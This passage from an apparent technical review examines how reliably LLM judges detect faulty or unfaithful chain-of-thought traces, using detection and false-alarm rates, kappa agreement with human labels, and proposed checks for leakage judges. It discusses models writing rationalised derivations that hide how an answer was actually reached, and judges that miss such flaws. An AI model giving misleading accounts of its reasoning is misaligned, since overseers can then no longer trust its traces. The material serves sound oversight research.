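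A judge can answer narrower questions about a trace without seeing the correct answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) used a judge to identify which multiple-choice option a trace reached. The prompt included the trace and the permitted letters but neither the question nor the correct answer, so the judge could not report the correct option instead of the one in the trace.

### Planted faults and false alarms

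Mittal and Arike started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. Three judges, all models from 2025, then looked for the error, given either the altered step and the steps before it or the whole solution. The researchers also ran the judges on the original solutions to measure how often they raised false alarms.

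| Judge | Fault caught, single step | False alarms, single step | Fault caught, whole solution | False alarms, whole solution | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The detection rates look impressive until one considers how many sound solutions the judges also flagged. Suppose a developer uses o4-mini to screen 1,000 whole solutions, of which 100 are faulty. It flags about 94 of the faulty solutions and 364 of the 900 sound ones. The share of flags that are correct is

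$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.942}{0.1 \times 0.942 + 0.9 \times 0.404} \approx 0.21.$$

In a dataset with few faulty solutions, nearly four out of five solutions the judge flagged would be sound. If half the solutions were faulty, 70% of its flags would be correct. A judge that works acceptably on a balanced test can therefore be nearly useless on a mostly clean dataset.

Checking one step at a time lowers the false-alarm rate per decision, but a trace requires many decisions. If o4-mini had a 10.4% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, independently of the others, it would flag at least one step in 76% of sound 13-step solutions. False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Yeadon and colleagues tried step-by-step judging on their physics traces and got a balanced accuracy of 0.614, slightly below the 0.637 they got from judging whole traces. Their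 step-by-step judges didn't have access to the later steps, which may explain part of the difference.

A better judge's flags can be more reliable. Without the reference answer, Fable 5 caught 72.6% of the faulty physics traces and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the clean ones. At those rates, 67% of its flags would be correct if a tenth of the traces were faulty. The comparison with o4-mini is rough because the tasks differ, but it shows that a low false-alarm rate can matter more than a high detection rate.

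The judges were worse at locating a fault than at noticing that one existed. The three mathematics judges named the exact step in 56% to 68% of the altered solutions, and when they were wrong, they tended to pick an earlier step. On the physics traces, judges named the exact step 26% of the time without the reference answer and 38% with it. Having the answer also made them more likely to flag a step after the true error. A developer who repairs traces by deleting the flagged step would often delete the wrong one.

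Mittal and Arike's other test is closer to answer leakage, because a rationalisation may assert its conclusion without the steps a derivation would include. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. At the 70% level, where a 13-step solution loses six steps, the average scores were still 2.95 from GPT-4.1, 3.29 from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.91 from o4-mini. GPT-4.1's average fell to 2.17 when it could also see the original solution and the deleted steps.

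That lower figure comes from a model, so it is a weak standard for the right score. But the judges' rankings of the damaged solutions also correlated weakly with the reference scores, at most 0.33 at the highest deletion level and less at the lower levels. One possible reason is that a capable judge fills in the missing steps as it reads, as a strong blind reader does.

These planted faults differ from leakage because an altered step conflicts with the steps around it, and the later steps still continue from the original version. In the circular pencil solution, every number is correct and every step agrees with the next. A judge has to notice that 168 came from the answer instead of from 7 × 24, which is a different skill from spotting a contradiction. The 94.2% detection rate therefore doesn't show how often a judge would catch a rationalisation.

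### Agreement with human labels

*FaithCoT-Bench* contains more than 1,000 traces from four models answering questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Two specialists labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful. They first worked independently, then discussed disagreements and uncertain cases, checked each other's labels, and discarded cases they could not resolve.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is

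$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two readers agree on 80% of traces and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6. The two specialists' final kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four subjects. These values describe labels after discussion, so they overstate how well two people would agree on a first reading.

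Shen and colleagues then used these labels to compare eleven methods. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) for two LLM judges, two counterfactual methods that alter or shorten the trace, two logit methods, and random guessing. Each average covers the four subjects and two models. The logit methods need token probabilities, so the researchers did not apply them to the commercial models.

| Method | Type | Average, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Average, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Range of scores |
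|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful-Judge (whole trace) | Judge | 72.2 | 52.3 | 41.6 to 79.2 |
| Step-Judge (each step) | Judge | 64.0 | 45.2 | 36.7 to 72.3 |
| Adding mistakes | Counterfactual | 52.1 | 37.6 | 15.4 to 66.7 |
| Early answering | Counterfactual | 45.4 | 36.5 | 10.7 to 63.2 |
| Answer tracing | Logit | 46.7 | – | 30.8 to 76.2 |
| Information gain | Logit | 37.7 | – | 9.5 to 57.8 |
| Random guessing | Baseline | 39.8 | 24.6 | 10.1 to 46.8 |

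Judges scored highest on average, but not in every test. On Gemini's biomedical traces, for example, removing steps scored 66.7 and Faithful-Judge scored 42.5. The paper describes the judges' scores as typically between 65 and 77, but that range fits few of its results other than Faithful-Judge's on the two open models. On Llama's logic traces, Faithful-Judge scored 77.7, compared with 60.8 reported for CIE-Scorer, the circuit-based detector described earlier. CIE-Scorer's published comparison used figures identical to Step-Judge's.

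The researchers suggest that scores are lower on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini because these models' explanations are more plausible and therefore harder to fault. Part of the drop, though, comes from these models producing fewer unfaithful traces, since F1 tends to fall when the thing to detect is rarer. Random guessing scored 15 points lower on these two models than on the other pair, and Faithful-Judge scored 20 points lower.

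A judge could also score well by detecting wrong answers. The specialists labelled 204 of the 393 wrong-answer traces as unfaithful, but only 185 of the 790 correct-answer traces. A rule that flagged every wrong answer, without considering the reasoning, would have an F1 score of 52 over the whole collection, which is higher than most of the averages in the table.

The most serious objection is that the specialists had to label faithfulness without observing the process that produced the answer, which is what faithfulness depends on. The paper acknowledges this and uses visible signs as a substitute, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. An LLM judge looks for the same signs in the same text, which gives it an advantage in matching the labels. Early answering instead tests whether the model needed the text. If a model settled on 18 before writing a flawless derivation, early answering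 might detect this while both the specialists and the judge called the trace faithful. The scores show that judges can imitate careful readers, but not that they detect rationalisation better than methods that intervene on the model.

### When the question is narrow

Judges can agree very closely with people when the text contains everything needed to decide. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a judge decided whether each trace was mainly an attempt to solve a problem or concluded that the problem was unsolvable. On 100 traces, the judge's kappa with each of two human readers was 0.94, compared with 0.96 between the two readers.

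Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied models that reason about images and asked judges a similarly narrow question, whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the trace. Three different judge models gave the same verdict in 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can make the same mistake.

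Judges can be unreliable even on a narrow question if its wording leaves room for interpretation. Zaman and Srivastava asked judges whether a trace explicitly stated that a hint had influenced the answer. gpt-oss-20b agreed with human labels on 80% of traces, but only 36% of the traces it flagged contained such a statement. The reported rates imply that about one trace in six did, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been about 83% accurate. GPT-4o did better, with 87% accuracy and 80% of its flags correct, but those figures imply that it missed most of the statements.

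Judges do much worse when the verdict requires expert knowledge. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a jury of three OpenAI models graded analyses of possible security flaws in code. Each model received the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, and classified the analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

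On 59 analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "correct". Two people given the same material agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.56, while the jury's kappa with either person was about 0.15. Across analyses from three models, people labelled 34 incorrect, and the jury marked only 4 of those as incorrect.

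In one case, the DeepSeek model wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy, causing an overflow. This cannot happen, because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. The jury unanimously labelled the analysis correct. When Li and colleagues required jurors to quote code as evidence for each condition of a flaw, the jury labelled almost no analysis correct and was no better at separating good analyses from bad ones.

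A leakage judge has to answer both kinds of question. It must decide whether a trace mentions a supplied answer, which is like the narrow questions on which judges can agree closely with people. It must also decide whether the trace's derivation is complete. This is like the physics and security questions, where a judge must understand the subject and not accept an explanation just because it sounds plausible. Good agreement with people on the first question is therefore no reason to trust the judge on the second.

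### Checks before relying on a judge

These results justify four checks on any judge that grades leakage:

1. **Separate the answer-blind and answer-visible passes.** The judge should grade self-containedness from the question and trace alone, and the developer should record that verdict before showing the judge the answer. When the physics judges could revise their verdicts after seeing the certified answer, they withdrew some correct flags along with many false ones. Dependence on the answer needs its own score from a later pass.

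2. **Swap the reference answer.** If the judge sees a reference while checking a derivation, the developer should repeat some cases with a different one. The pencil derivation is equally sound whether the prompt gives 18 or 20 as the correct answer, so a changed verdict reveals bias. For dependence scores, this test works only on answer-blind traces. A trace written from 18 really does depend less on 20, so its score should change.

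3. **Measure false alarms on answer-blind traces.** These traces should come from the same model and problems as the ones under inspection, and they should end in correct answers. None of them can depend on a supplied answer, so every flag for such dependence is false. If a judge flags 10 of 200, its false-alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. The developer can then calculate how many flags would be correct in a dataset where leakage is rare.

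4. **Compare each label with human verdicts.** Two people who know the subject should label a sample independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developer should calculate their agreement before they discuss it. Overall accuracy is not enough when one verdict is much more common, so the comparison should also give the share of flags that are correct and the share of real cases caught.
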